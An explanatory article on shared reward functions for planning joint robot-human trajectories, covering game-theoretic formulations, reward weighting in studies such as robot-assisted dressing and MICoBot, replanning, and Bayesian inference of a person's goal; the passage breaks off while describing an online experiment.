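# Shared reward functions for planning between robots and people: joint trajectories, conventions and mismatched goals

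## What it means for a robot and a person to share a reward

In human-robot interaction, a shared reward is a single function that scores what a robot and a person do together, on the assumption that both try to make the score as high as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. Much of robot planning consists of writing such a function and then searching for behaviour with a high total reward. With a shared function, the robot's software computes the best course of action for both parties, carries out the robot's part and assumes the person will do the rest. How well this works depends on whether several assumptions about the person hold, and these are easy to miss because they are all contained in one line of mathematics.

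A robot and a person are setting a table for four. The state is everything about the scene that matters for what happens next: where the plates and cutlery are, where the robot stands and what its gripper holds, and where the person is and what they carry. An action is what one of them does in one time step, such as placing a plate or waiting. The horizon is the number of steps that count, here eight. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over the horizon, and a joint trajectory includes the actions of both the robot and the person.

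Suppose the team earns one point for each item put in its place and loses half a point for each step while the table is unfinished. The cumulative reward is the total over all steps. The person needs one step to place a plate or a set of cutlery. The robot needs one step for a plate but two for a set of cutlery, because its gripper has trouble handling forks. If the robot places the four plates while the person lays the four sets, they finish in four steps and collect 8 − 2 = 6 points. If the person only watches, the robot places four plates and two sets within the eight-step limit, and the total is 6 − 4 = 2. The robot performs no worse in the second case, but its score is lower because it also depends on the person, whom the robot does not control.

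### Two agents, two rewards

Nothing in the scene guarantees that the person is counting the same points. The general formulation therefore starts with two reward functions. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes interaction as a game between two players, with a state $x$ made up of a world part, a robot part and a human part. (The split has lasted: Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, still use it, and add that the robot gets the human part only through sensors that may be noisy or partial.) Write $u_R$ for the robot's actions and $u_H$ for the person's. Over a horizon of $T$ steps, the two totals are

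$$R_R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_R), \qquad R_H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_H).$$

The parameters $\theta$ determine what each agent cares about, such as how much a minute's delay matters compared with a chipped plate. Both reward functions take both agents' actions as inputs, and neither agent has to know the other's parameters.

If the robot could choose the person's actions as well as its own, it would maximise $R_R$ over both. Because it can choose only its own, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) defines the robot's best policy (a rule that maps states to actions) as the one with the highest expected reward, given what the robot can predict about the person's policy. The hard part is making that prediction. One could assume that the person solves the game rationally, but few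 researchers make this assumption in full, for good reasons.

Planning jointly for a robot and a person can take a lot of computation. If each has ten actions, there are a hundred joint actions at every step and $10^{16}$ joint action sequences over eight steps. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the horizon, avoids listing them all, but how much it helps depends on the rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, collects the known results. If the agents have the same reward and both see the whole state, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states times the number of joint actions. If their rewards differ in an arbitrary way, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. Real robot arms and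 cars also move through continuous space, which has to be approximated by a finite set of states before the states can be counted.

The robot also isn't given the person's $\theta_H$, which varies from person to person, and inferring it from behaviour is a research field in itself. Even if the robot knows both rewards, the game may have several solutions, and solving it does not reveal which one the person has in mind. Dragan raises this problem for rewards that differ. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect it in most real problems even when the two rewards are identical, and they are right, as a small table will show.

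Game-theoretic solutions require each player to hold correct beliefs about what the other will do and to choose optimally given those beliefs. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) summarises decades of laboratory evidence that people regularly depart from this. They reason only a few steps about the other player, give up money for fairness, and in rock-paper-scissors tend to repeat winning moves and drop losing ones. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions from people playing one of more than 2,400 two-player games for the first time. A neural network trained on those decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did. Most of this evidence comes from abstract games with payoffs in a grid, often with some conflict of interest, so it applies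 only loosely to a robot and a person laying a table. People's limited reasoning about the other player probably carries over, but their sacrifices for fairness may matter less where there is nothing to divide.

### Setting the rewards equal

Assuming a shared reward, $r_H = r_R$, removes some of these difficulties. The game becomes a common-payoff game, in which both players always receive the same reward. To see what remains of the problem, suppose the robot and the person each choose one job at the start and keep it for all eight steps. The entries are the cumulative rewards from the scoring rule above.

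| | Person carries plates | Person lays cutlery |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot carries plates** | 0 | 6 |
| **Robot lays cutlery** | 4 | 0 |

When both choose the same job, half the items never reach the table, and the time penalty cancels the points for the rest. The robot needs all eight steps when it takes the cutlery, so that division earns 4 points and the other earns 6.

A best response is the action that maximises an agent's own reward, given what the other does. If the person lays cutlery, the robot's best response is to carry plates, which earns 6 rather than 0. If the person carries plates, it is to lay cutlery, which earns 4 rather than 0. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing its own alone. The table has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, with rewards of 6 and 4. In a third, the robot carries plates with probability 0.4 and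 otherwise lays cutlery, while the person lays cutlery with probability 0.4 and otherwise carries plates. The expected reward is 2.4, since they pick the same job almost half the time.

So there are several equilibria even though both parties want the same thing. Garrido-Merchán proves that every joint plan with the highest possible shared reward is an equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited one agent would raise the shared reward above its maximum. The converse is false, and a team can settle into an equilibrium whose reward is below the maximum by any amount. Suppose two agents earn 0 if both choose the old routine, $K$ if both choose the new one, and lose $P$ if they choose differently. Staying with the old routine is an equilibrium for every positive $P$, however large $K$ is, because an agent that switches alone lowers the shared reward from 0 to $-P$.

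The equation $r_H = r_R$ can also be read in two ways, which call for different robots. Dragan starts from a version in which an engineer writes down a reward for the robot and assumes the person has it too, an assumption that may be wrong from the outset. Nikolaidis and colleagues use the equation to describe a robot that assists a human leader, such as a mechanic with a preferred order of work. The reward is the person's, and the robot has to adopt it. Recent work on assistance games, such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), builds this second reading into the model with a shared reward whose parameter only the person observes. Under this reading the rewards agree by definition, and the robot's error is in its estimate of them.

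### Three claims about the person

Dragan's name for the simplest version of the game is the perfect collaboration model. The two rewards are equal, both agents know it, and the person's actions follow the plan that is best for the pair:

$$(\mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H^*) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R,\, \mathbf{u}_H} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H).$$

Here $x^0$ is the starting state and the bold letters are whole sequences of actions. The formula treats the person, in Dragan's words, as "some additional degrees of freedom that the robot can actuate". Computing the maximum is then a large but ordinary planning problem. Dragan reports that the model is useful as long as the robot recomputes the plan at every step, since people deviate from the plan almost immediately. Dragan gives three possible reasons for this, each corresponding to one of the model's assumptions about the person: that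 they have the robot's reward, that both parties know this, and that the person acts optimally on it.

Any one of the three claims can be false while the other two are true. For example, the robot may have computed the 6-point plan and be heading for the plates when the person opens the cupboard and takes out a plate.

The plates may be heirlooms from the person's grandmother that the person would rather nobody else touched. The task reward has no term for this preference, so the two rewards differ. Nobody can know that the rewards are equal when they are not, but the person can still believe it. The person assumes that a household robot leaves heirlooms alone, and can plan well on that assumption. The 4-point division may even be the best one available under the person's own reward.

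The person might instead care about exactly the items and minutes that the robot's reward counts, and plan well, but think the robot is there to clear away after the meal. Expecting no help, they start with the plates. Only the mutual knowledge is missing. Knowing each other's reward would not be quite enough to restore it, because a person who knows that the robot is trying to lay the table may still suspect that its planner treats people as obstacles, and so step back and wait for it to pass.

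Alternatively, the person may know all of this and still take a plate because the cupboard is closer than the drawer. The choice looks good for the next step, but over the whole task the team scores two points fewer if the robot switches to cutlery, and zero if it carries on with the plates.

The robot's camera can record the same movement whichever claim is false, but each case needs a different repair. The repair may be a new term in the reward, a sentence of explanation to the person, or a planner that expects short-sighted choices. A log of departures from the plan is therefore not enough for someone judging the robot to tell which claim was false.

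All three claims can be true and the robot and the person can still collide. Suppose the robot has a better gripper, so that both divisions of labour earn 6. If the robot picks the plan in which it carries the plates, and the person picks the equally good plan in which the person carries them, the total is 0. The formula doesn't show this problem, because a computer that evaluates it returns one maximising pair and assigns half of it to each agent. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that treating a common-payoff game as a problem for one planner is exact when a central controller issues everyone's actions, but leaves open whether agents who choose separately will arrive at the same optimum. They need a shared rule for breaking ties or some signal that both can see, and a person and a robot who have just met may have neither.

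### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its use with people. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games, in which several players' actions jointly influence how a state changes at each step. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, studied the cooperative case, in which all agents have the same utility function, and asked how far single-agent planning methods carry over to it. The main difficulty was coordination, for which Boutilier discussed conventions either imposed by a designer or learned by the agents, and proposed handling both at the level of individual states.

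In Boutilier's model every agent has the same information. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) dropped that assumption in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2000 conference paper later put online. Their agents share a reward but each receives its own observations, as when two robots push a box and lose time whenever they stop to communicate. They proved that planning for even two such agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, later identified easier classes of the problem, some of them solvable in polynomial time.

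An example from Garrido-Merchán shows that even a team with a single goal can do worse when its members observe different things. A victim is behind one of two doors. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each must enter a door. The team earns 10 points if both choose correctly and loses 10 if both choose wrongly. A planner who saw both signals would average 6 points. If the team loses 2 points when the rescuers split up, they do best to follow their own signals, for an average of 5.36. With the same signals but a penalty of 20 for splitting up, their best plan is to ignore the signals and always enter the same agreed door, which averages 0. A person and a robot are in a similar position, since neither sees everything the other has noticed. The perfect collaboration model, in which both see everything relevant, leaves this out.

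Dragan's 2017 paper, which summarizes several years of work with colleagues, connected this line of thought to physical robots and people. It presents the full two-player game as the problem one would like to solve, and a series of research projects as different ways to simplify it. The first simplification is the perfect collaboration model. The next keeps the shared reward but has the person choose greedily, one step at a time. Another, for driving, gives the person a different reward that the robot knows, and has them respond to the robot's plan without trying to influence it. Later versions drop the assumption that the robot knows the person's reward, and then the assumption that the person knows what the robot will do.

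## Writing the reward down and checking whether the person has it too

The reward for laying the table had two terms, items placed and steps taken, and neither depended on how hard the person worked. Most designers of shared rewards also score some mix of each party's effort, the person's comfort, the force of any contact and the risk of injury. They then combine the scores into one number that a planner can use to rank joint trajectories.

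The usual combination is a weighted sum. Call each measured quantity a feature, $\phi_i$, and give it a weight $w_i$, negative for things to avoid. A joint trajectory $\xi$ then scores

$$R(\xi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\phi_i(\xi).$$

Researchers in human-robot interaction commonly model people's preferences in this form, according to *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023). The weights act as exchange rates. If a second of delay has weight −1 and a newton of peak force has weight −2, the robot will press one newton harder whenever that saves more than two seconds.

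Time and force are easy to measure, but comfort has to be estimated from other measurements. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) built a reward for a robot arm that hands a mug to someone making coffee. The reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1. The score for physical ease depends on how far the person's wrist and elbow stay from the limits of their range. The score for mental ease depends on how soon the person starts moving after the robot does, and how steadily their head points at the mug. The third score is higher when the robot uses less energy.

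Each score had a weight of one third. Afterwards the twelve participants compared the terms in pairs, and their choices implied average weights of 0.33 for mental ease, 0.26 for physical ease and 0.41 for the robot's term. Elsewhere the questionnaire described the robot's term as the "appropriateness and fluency" of its motion, so the 0.41 probably has little to do with how much electricity the robot used. For two participants, the mental-ease score that the robot was maximising did not track their comfort at all. One forced herself to concentrate whatever the robot did, and the other's attention wandered when the robot was easiest to predict.

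### What a second of the person's time costs

Suppose a job takes the person 10 seconds or the robot 25. Let the cost, the negative of the reward, be the completion time plus $a$ times the person's working time. The cost is then $10 + 10a$ if the person does the job and 25 if the robot does. These are equal at $a = 1.5$, so the person gets the job when $a$ is below 1.5 and the robot gets it when $a$ is above, even though neither's speed has changed. A designer who minimises completion time alone has set $a$ to zero, perhaps without noticing, and the person gets every job they can do faster than the robot.

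Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, put a weight of this kind into MICoBot, a household system in which a robot and a person settle aloud who does which step. For each step $k$ the planner estimates how long the person would need, $t_{H,k}$, and how long the robot would need, $t_{R,k}$, with the robot's likely failures counted as lost time. Written as a cost, the planner's objective is to minimise

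$$\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{person's steps}} \frac{\alpha}{p_k}\, t_{H,k} \;+ \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{robot's steps}} t_{R,k}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the human-effort factor, and $p_k$ is the probability that the person will agree to do the step if asked. A large language model estimates $p_k$ from the conversation so far. The planner treats the person's explicit requests as constraints on who does what. If no workable plan satisfies the constraints, the planner drops the most recent constraint and the robot explains what it cannot do.

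The robot and the person take turns in MICoBot, so completion time is the sum of their working times, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $1 + a$ in the example above. The break-even value for the 10-second job is therefore 2.5. Yu and colleagues used 10 in their trials with people. At that value, if the person is certain to agree, the robot keeps the job unless its expected time is more than 100 seconds. If the person has a 50% chance of agreeing, the threshold rises to 200 seconds. In a simulated run with $\alpha$ at 0.3, which gives human effort little weight, the planner first gave all five steps of a task to the person. After one refusal, the estimate of $p$ fell to 0.25 and most of the steps went to the robot.

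Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a plain language-model planner that had the same $\alpha$ and the same description of the task. The tasks were opening a package and pouring it into a bowl, assembling a toy car and packing a gift box. The team finished 78 per cent of the tasks with MICoBot and 28 per cent with the other planner. With MICoBot, people did 40 per cent of the steps and worked for 94 seconds on average, compared with 18 per cent and 23 seconds with the other planner. Even so, 78 per cent of them preferred MICoBot, presumably because more of the tasks got finished. People at first accepted 55 per cent of MICoBot's requests, and negotiation, in which the robot explained itself or offered to split the work, raised this to 86 per cent.

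These results support the whole system more than its reward. The language-model planner failed all six gift-box trials because it gave the robot steps it could not perform, such as putting on the lid, whereas MICoBot had learned in simulation what the robot could do. Yu and colleagues did not vary $\alpha$ with real participants. When they removed the willingness estimate in simulation, successes fell only from 51 to 50 out of 80 trials.

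The estimate still lets the planner allow for a person who does not want what the reward prescribes, but only crudely. A refusal may mean that the person is on the phone, hates wrapping ribbons, or thinks the robot should do the work, and dividing by $p$ treats all of these the same way, by giving more weight to the person's time. Yu and colleagues also concede that effort needs a better definition than time alone.

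### The term that nobody had needed before

A missing feature can do more harm than a badly chosen weight, as *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Clegg, Erickson and colleagues, 2019) showed. The researchers trained a simulated robot and a simulated person together to get the person's arm into a hospital gown. By design, both learned from the same reward. The researchers began with a reward from earlier work on a simulated character that dressed itself. It increased as the limb moved into the garment and penalised stretched cloth and awkward posture.

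When a robot did the pulling, that reward led it to use large forces, shoving the person or stretching the garment against their neck. The original reward was for a character dressing itself, so it had not needed a term for force from a partner. Clegg and colleagues added a penalty on the largest force the person felt. They also gave a bonus when the sleeve was far enough up the arm and stopped rewarding progress after that, so that the robot gained nothing by pulling further.

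For the one-armed gown task, progress had a weight of 40 and force a weight of 5. The force penalty ran from roughly 0 for light contact to −1 for heavy contact and then levelled off, so force could never subtract more than 5 points a step, and pushing even harder added almost no penalty. That may be why the peak force stayed below 50 newtons in only 9 per cent of episodes with an unimpaired person. The researchers then added a penalty that kept growing in proportion to the force. When they applied it from the start of training, the robot learned to hold the gown just out of reach, so the success rate was zero. When they applied it to a robot and person that had already learned the task, the peak force stayed below 50 newtons in 95 per cent of episodes. With a simulated person who had weak muscles, that share rose only from 33 to 65 per cent.

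The weights also determined which parts of the body the person moved. The penalty for moving the torso away from its resting pose had a weight of 40, while the penalty for moving the right arm, the one going into the sleeve, had a weight of 0.5. These weights suit someone with a mobile shoulder, but they would be a poor guess for someone with a frozen one, and the simulated person had no way to signal that they were wrong.

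Later work tested robot-assisted dressing on real people, who could object. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), Hao, Wang and colleagues again rewarded progress and penalised excessive force, and ran 264 dressing trials with 12 participants. Their robot covered 85 per cent of the arm's length on average, and participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. A trial ended if the force passed 18 newtons or the participant asked to stop, so safety did not depend on the reward alone.

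### Where adding things up fails

In a weighted sum, a large enough saving of time will outweigh any harm, so a designer who wants to rule out a harm entirely should set a hard limit outside the sum. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that in continuous domains no single combined score can reproduce a strict order of priorities, such as putting safety first and considering speed only among equally safe plans.

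An alternative is to multiply several factors to get the robot's cost for each job, as Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) do in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*. The robot takes the job with the lowest positive cost, so a zero in any factor rules a job out, for instance when the person is already handling the part. They chose a product partly to avoid tuning weights, but they still had to set the factor for a spoken wish, which is either 100 or a hundredth.

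Weighted sums also rule out some reasonable compromises. In the earlier example, where the job takes the person 10 seconds or the robot 25, the two might also be able to split it, finishing in 19 seconds with 5 seconds of work by the person. The cost of splitting is then $19 + 5a$, which is lower than the cost of the robot working alone only if $a$ is below 1.2, and lower than the cost of the person working alone only if $a$ is above 1.8. No value of $a$ meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects splitting, even though many people would choose it.

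*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) explains the general problem and works on a remedy, minimising the largest weighted cost instead of the total. With a weight of 1 on completion time and 3 on the person's work, the largest cost is 19 for splitting the job, 25 for the robot alone and 30 for the person alone, so this method chooses splitting. Each compromise that no other plan beats on all counts can be reached with some choice of weights. But finding the best path this way on a graph of discrete positions is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient exact method, whereas the weighted sum needs only polynomial time. The paper's approximate search ran 10 to 100 times faster than earlier planners of this type.

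### Testing the weights

Clegg and colleagues set their weights by trial for each garment, which is normal practice and often miserable. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe the usual experience: a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one setting breaks it in another. They let people write a separate reward for each setting and used statistical inference to find a common one behind them. This took 51.4 per cent less time on average than tuning one reward for all settings at once, and the result did better in new settings. (A robot can also infer weights from what people do.)

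Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function, and several also apply to a shared reward. A designer can show the person two recorded runs, ask which was better, and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. The designer can also find a trade that leaves the total reward unchanged and ask whether the person is indifferent to it. With $a = 1.5$, one such trade is 10 seconds of work to save 15 seconds of waiting, which someone with a sore back may find absurd. A third check is to list the outcomes the person cares about and look for any that the reward leaves out.

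Knox and colleagues also advise rewarding outcomes instead of the designer's ideas about how to reach them. Of the 19 papers on learned driving they reviewed, 13 used rewards that broke this rule. One of these rewards penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

Such comparisons depend on people answering accurately. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a measure of agreement between a person's preferences and a reward's, warns that the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences are not their real ones. This happened in the mug study, where one participant complained that the robot had not made grasping easier, although it had settled on the settings he said he preferred.

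### Is it the person's reward too?

A reward can pass all these tests with its designer even if the person working with the robot doesn't share it. Someone building or judging the robot should be able to answer five questions before assuming that the person does.

1. Who bears each cost? In a factory the firm gains from a short completion time and the worker gets the strain. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes planners that weigh completion time against a worker's energy use and mental workload, and others that limit fatigue across a team. It leaves open what a fair allocation would be. A weight on the team's total fatigue can be satisfied by exhausting one person.

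2. What was the person told? MICoBot's participants heard the main steps of the task, and heard that they should act like someone busy at home who helps now and then. They also had to finish any step they agreed to do. The script contained nothing about the robot counting a second of their time as ten of its own. People who have been told the goal may still have no idea of the trade-offs, and a good result under such instructions says little about people who received none.

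3. What are they paid or graded on? A warehouse worker on piece rates wants items out of the door, and one on an hourly wage may prefer a pace they can keep up until evening. A participant with a flat fee may mostly want to go home. If the robot's reward counts minutes, it matches these people to very different degrees.

4. Which preferences are missing? Merlo and colleagues had 14 people assemble tangram figures with a robot arm under two arrangements. In one, people picked their own pieces, could tell the robot what they wanted, and the robot worked around them. In the other, the system assigned pieces to both, favouring those closest to the person. That is sensible if reaching is the only cost. Nearly everyone felt forced, frustration was higher, and assembly took longer. The cost function had no term for getting to choose. One participant did prefer the assignments, trusting that the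 robot was optimising the collaboration, so even this preference isn't universal.

5. Can the goal change during the task? Someone whose sleeve is half on may need to scratch their head, and Hao and colleagues tested their robot on such movements. Merlo and colleagues let people make a new request midway. A reward fixed at the start needs at least a way for the person to interrupt it.

Dragan discusses two cases where the answers differ sharply, a handover and a lane merge. In the handover, the reward for both parties is the negative of the physical strain on the person who takes the object. That person has good reason to want little strain, so a shared reward is a reasonable starting point, even if it leaves out any dislike the person has of robot arms coming close.

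A self-driving car shares its passenger's objective, but not that of other drivers. Everyone wants to avoid a crash, so their rewards have that term in common, but they compete for gaps in the traffic. Suppose that merging ahead of another car saves the passenger 4 seconds and delays the driver behind by 1. A planner that treats them all as one team calculates a net gain of 3 seconds and predicts that the driver behind will brake, even though that driver gets none of the 4 seconds. The driver may brake anyway, out of courtesy or to avoid a collision, but the car can't learn that from its own reward.

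## Computing a joint trajectory and replanning when the person departs from it

Once a designer has written down a reward and has some reason to think that the person shares it, the robot's software can search for the joint trajectory with the highest total. Starting from the state $x^t$ that the robot observes now, it solves

$$(\mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H^*) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R,\, \mathbf{u}_H} \sum_{k=t}^{T} r(x^k, u_R^k, u_H^k), \qquad x^{k+1} = f(x^k, u_R^k, u_H^k).$$

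This is the perfect collaboration model restarted at the present moment, where $f$ models how the scene changes when both agents act.

One maximisation is enough because the planner chooses the person's actions as well as the robot's. If the person were a separate decision-maker, the robot would have to predict their choices, which depend on what they expect the robot to do, which depends in turn on what they think the robot expects of them. A single planner avoids this circularity, and the problem has the same form as planning for one robot with extra joints. A planner for a seven-jointed arm picks seven numbers at each step, or fourteen if it also plans for a seven-jointed model of the person's arm. The designer can therefore keep the tools that already work for a robot alone, such as an optimiser that improves a whole path or an integer program for assigning jobs.

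*Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies the idea almost literally. Its robot planned the posture of the person's arm along with its own motion while the two drilled or carried a large object together. The researchers compared the planned joint angles with those of three people who drilled. The two people who carried objects had better ergonomic scores than with a planner that only moved from point to point. Holding the same object helped, because the robot could steer the person's arm towards the planned posture, whereas a robot laying a table can't steer its partner this way.

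The robot therefore usually carries out $\mathbf{u}_R^*$ but cannot make the person carry out $\mathbf{u}_H^*$. It can still use the person's half of the plan. *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (2017) describes HATP, an early planner whose shared plans let a robot anticipate the person's actions, suggest what to do next, ask for help, and notice when the person has stopped taking part. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022), which extends HATP, treats the person as uncontrollable even when they are cooperative and rational, and gives the robot a separate model of the person's decisions.

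### Solve, act, look, solve again

The simplest protection against a person who ignores $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ is to throw most of the plan away. The robot works in a loop:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It solves the joint problem from that state to the horizon.
3. It carries out only the first action of its own half.
4. It observes what the person did and goes back to step 2.

Control engineers call this model predictive control. A model that is wrong about the far future does limited damage, because the robot never acts on that part of the plan.

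In the table-laying task, suppose the person and the robot both place a plate in the first step, although the 6-point plan assigned the cutlery to the person, and the person cooperates from then on. Two plates and four sets of cutlery remain. If the robot replans, it places the two plates and can then help with the cutlery, and the team finishes after five steps with 5.5 points, half a point less than under the original plan.

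When a robot replans at every step and two plans are nearly equal, a small change in where someone stands can change which plan is better. The robot may then switch jobs back and forth while the person tries to work out what it is doing. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) describes an assembly system that replans only after the person intervenes or something unexpected happens. It then picks a new assignment that differs as little as possible from the old one, keeping every job where it was if that is still feasible. This makes the robot more predictable, at some loss of calculated efficiency.

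### When replanning isn't enough

Two jobs lie on a line, at positions 0 and 11. The person starts at 5 and the robot at 6. Both move one unit per step, and whoever reaches a job completes it at once. The shared reward is minus the time until both jobs are done. In the best joint plan, the person goes left to 0 and the robot goes right to 11, and both arrive after 5 steps.

Now let the person walk right instead, towards 11. The robot replans at every step from the two positions.

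| Steps taken | Person at | Robot at | Steps left under the original division | Steps left if they swap jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The original division always looks one step better, because the robot is always one unit further to the right. Each new plan therefore has the person turn round immediately, but they keep moving right. After 5 steps, the robot completes the job at 11, with the person just behind it at 10. If the person turns back then, they need 10 more steps to reach 0, and the team finishes after 15 steps.

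The planner uses the person's current position but discards the evidence of where they are going. Replanning more often would not help, since the robot already replans after every step. If the robot concluded after one step that the person was heading for 11, it would turn round at position 7 and reach 0 at step 8. The person would have completed the job at 11 by then, so the team would finish at step 8.

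A robot that had known the person's goal from the start would have finished at step 6. The person's choice therefore delays the team by only one step compared with the best plan, and the robot's failure to adapt adds another nine. Each step of delay in recognising the goal adds two steps to the total, because the robot walks one step the wrong way and then has to walk it back.

### Inferring a goal from movement

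To recognise the goal, the robot needs a model of how someone with a given goal moves. Requiring perfectly efficient movement would be too strict, because one sidestep around a chair would then rule out the true goal for good. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model. If the person is at $h_t$ and wants to reach goal $g$, the probability that they move next to $h_{t+1}$ is

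$$P(h_{t+1} \mid g, h_t) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta V_g(h_{t+1})\big)}{\sum_{h'} \exp\big(\beta V_g(h')\big)}.$$

The sum runs over the positions the person could move to. $V_g(h)$ is the value of being at $h$ for someone who wants $g$, and it rises as they get closer to $g$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks better moves. At $\beta = 0$ every move is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the best one.

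Bayes' rule then turns movements into beliefs about goals. After each step the robot multiplies its previous probability for each goal by the probability of the observed step under that goal, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

$$P(g \mid h_{0:t+1}) \propto P(h_{t+1} \mid g, h_t)\, P(g \mid h_{0:t}).$$

On the line, suppose the value is minus the distance to the goal and the person can step left or right. A step to the right is then $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely for someone heading to 11 as for someone heading to 0. With $\beta = 1$, that ratio is about 7.4. If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two goals, one step to the right raises the probability of 11 to 0.88.

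A robot that trusts its own plan, though, would start out expecting the person to follow it. Suppose it is initially 90 per cent sure that the person will go to 0. With $\beta = 1$, it needs two steps of evidence before 11 becomes the more probable goal, and the team finishes at 10. With $\beta = 0.5$, it needs three steps, and the team finishes at 12. With $\beta = 0.25$, it needs five, by which time the robot has already reached 11 and the inference is useless. A designer who sets $\beta$ low to be cautious about erratic people may end up with a robot that learns the person's goal too late to act on it.

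Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, joined this kind of inference to a planner that hands out jobs. Their value function was slightly richer than minus the distance:

$$V_g(h) = \gamma^{d} U - c\,\frac{\gamma - \gamma^{d}}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $d$ is the distance from $h$ to the goal, $U$ the reward for arriving, $c$ the cost of each step on the way, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under this function, a step towards a distant goal raises the value by less than a step towards a near one. Early movements across a large room are therefore weaker evidence, and the robot is slower to commit when it has the most to gain from committing early.

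The robot takes the most probable goal $\hat g$ and solves for the division of jobs that finishes soonest:

$$\min_{\text{assignment, order}} \;\max_{j}\; t_j \quad \text{subject to the person's first job being } \hat g.$$

Here $t_j$ is the time at which job $j$ is complete. Liu and colleagues solved this as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns, such as who takes which job, must be whole numbers. Further constraints assigned each single-person job to exactly one agent and required both agents to be present for jobs that needed two. In the line example, the added constraint breaks the deadlock because, with the person committed to 11, the optimal plan sends the robot to 0.

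The robot doesn't have to infer why the person chose 11. They may have a hidden preference, a wrong idea of what the robot will do, or poor judgement of distances, and the robot responds the same way in each case. The correction is also modest, because the planner drops its prediction for one job and then goes back to assuming that the person will act optimally.

Acting on the single most probable goal also discards information, because the robot treats a 51 per cent probability like certainty. On the line, it might do better to wait. If the robot stands still for the first step and then goes where it is needed, the team finishes at 7 instead of 8 when the person wants 11, and at 6 instead of 5 when the person wants 0. Other systems relax other assumptions of the method. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) adds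 a fixed probability that the person working with an assembly robot changes goals between updates.

A robot can also act in ways that give it evidence of the person's goal sooner. In Ghose and colleagues' cooking tasks, the robot did the steps that many recipes share, such as fetching yoghurt and water, which led the person to add the distinctive ingredients early. While making a smoothie, a physical robot became certain of the recipe by step 10, though this required one extra step at the beginning. One of the researchers played the person, so these trials show that the method runs on a real robot but show little about how other people would react.

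### Three robots and 196 people

Liu and colleagues tested inference and replanning in an online experiment. They recruited 234 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of a technical error. Each participant steered a cartoon person on a scooter by clicking on the job they wanted to do next, while a robot moved around the same screen. Each layout had five or six jobs. Either agent could do some of these alone, and the others needed both at once. The participants and the robot could not communicate.

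Each participant worked with three robots, for 45 rounds in total. The fixed robot made one optimal plan for the pair and kept to its half, replanning only when the plan broke down, such as when each agent was waiting at a different two-agent job. The reactive robot replanned each time the person completed a job. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way to a job. For half the participants, it learned which job the person had chosen as soon as they clicked on it. For the other half, it inferred the job from the scooter's path.

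The researchers made the scooter veer to one side before correcting its course, because the robot would nearly always have inferred the goal correctly at once from a straight path. As a result, the inferring robot's estimate of the goal was wrong 27 per cent of the time on average, and between 15 and 41 per cent depending on the layout.

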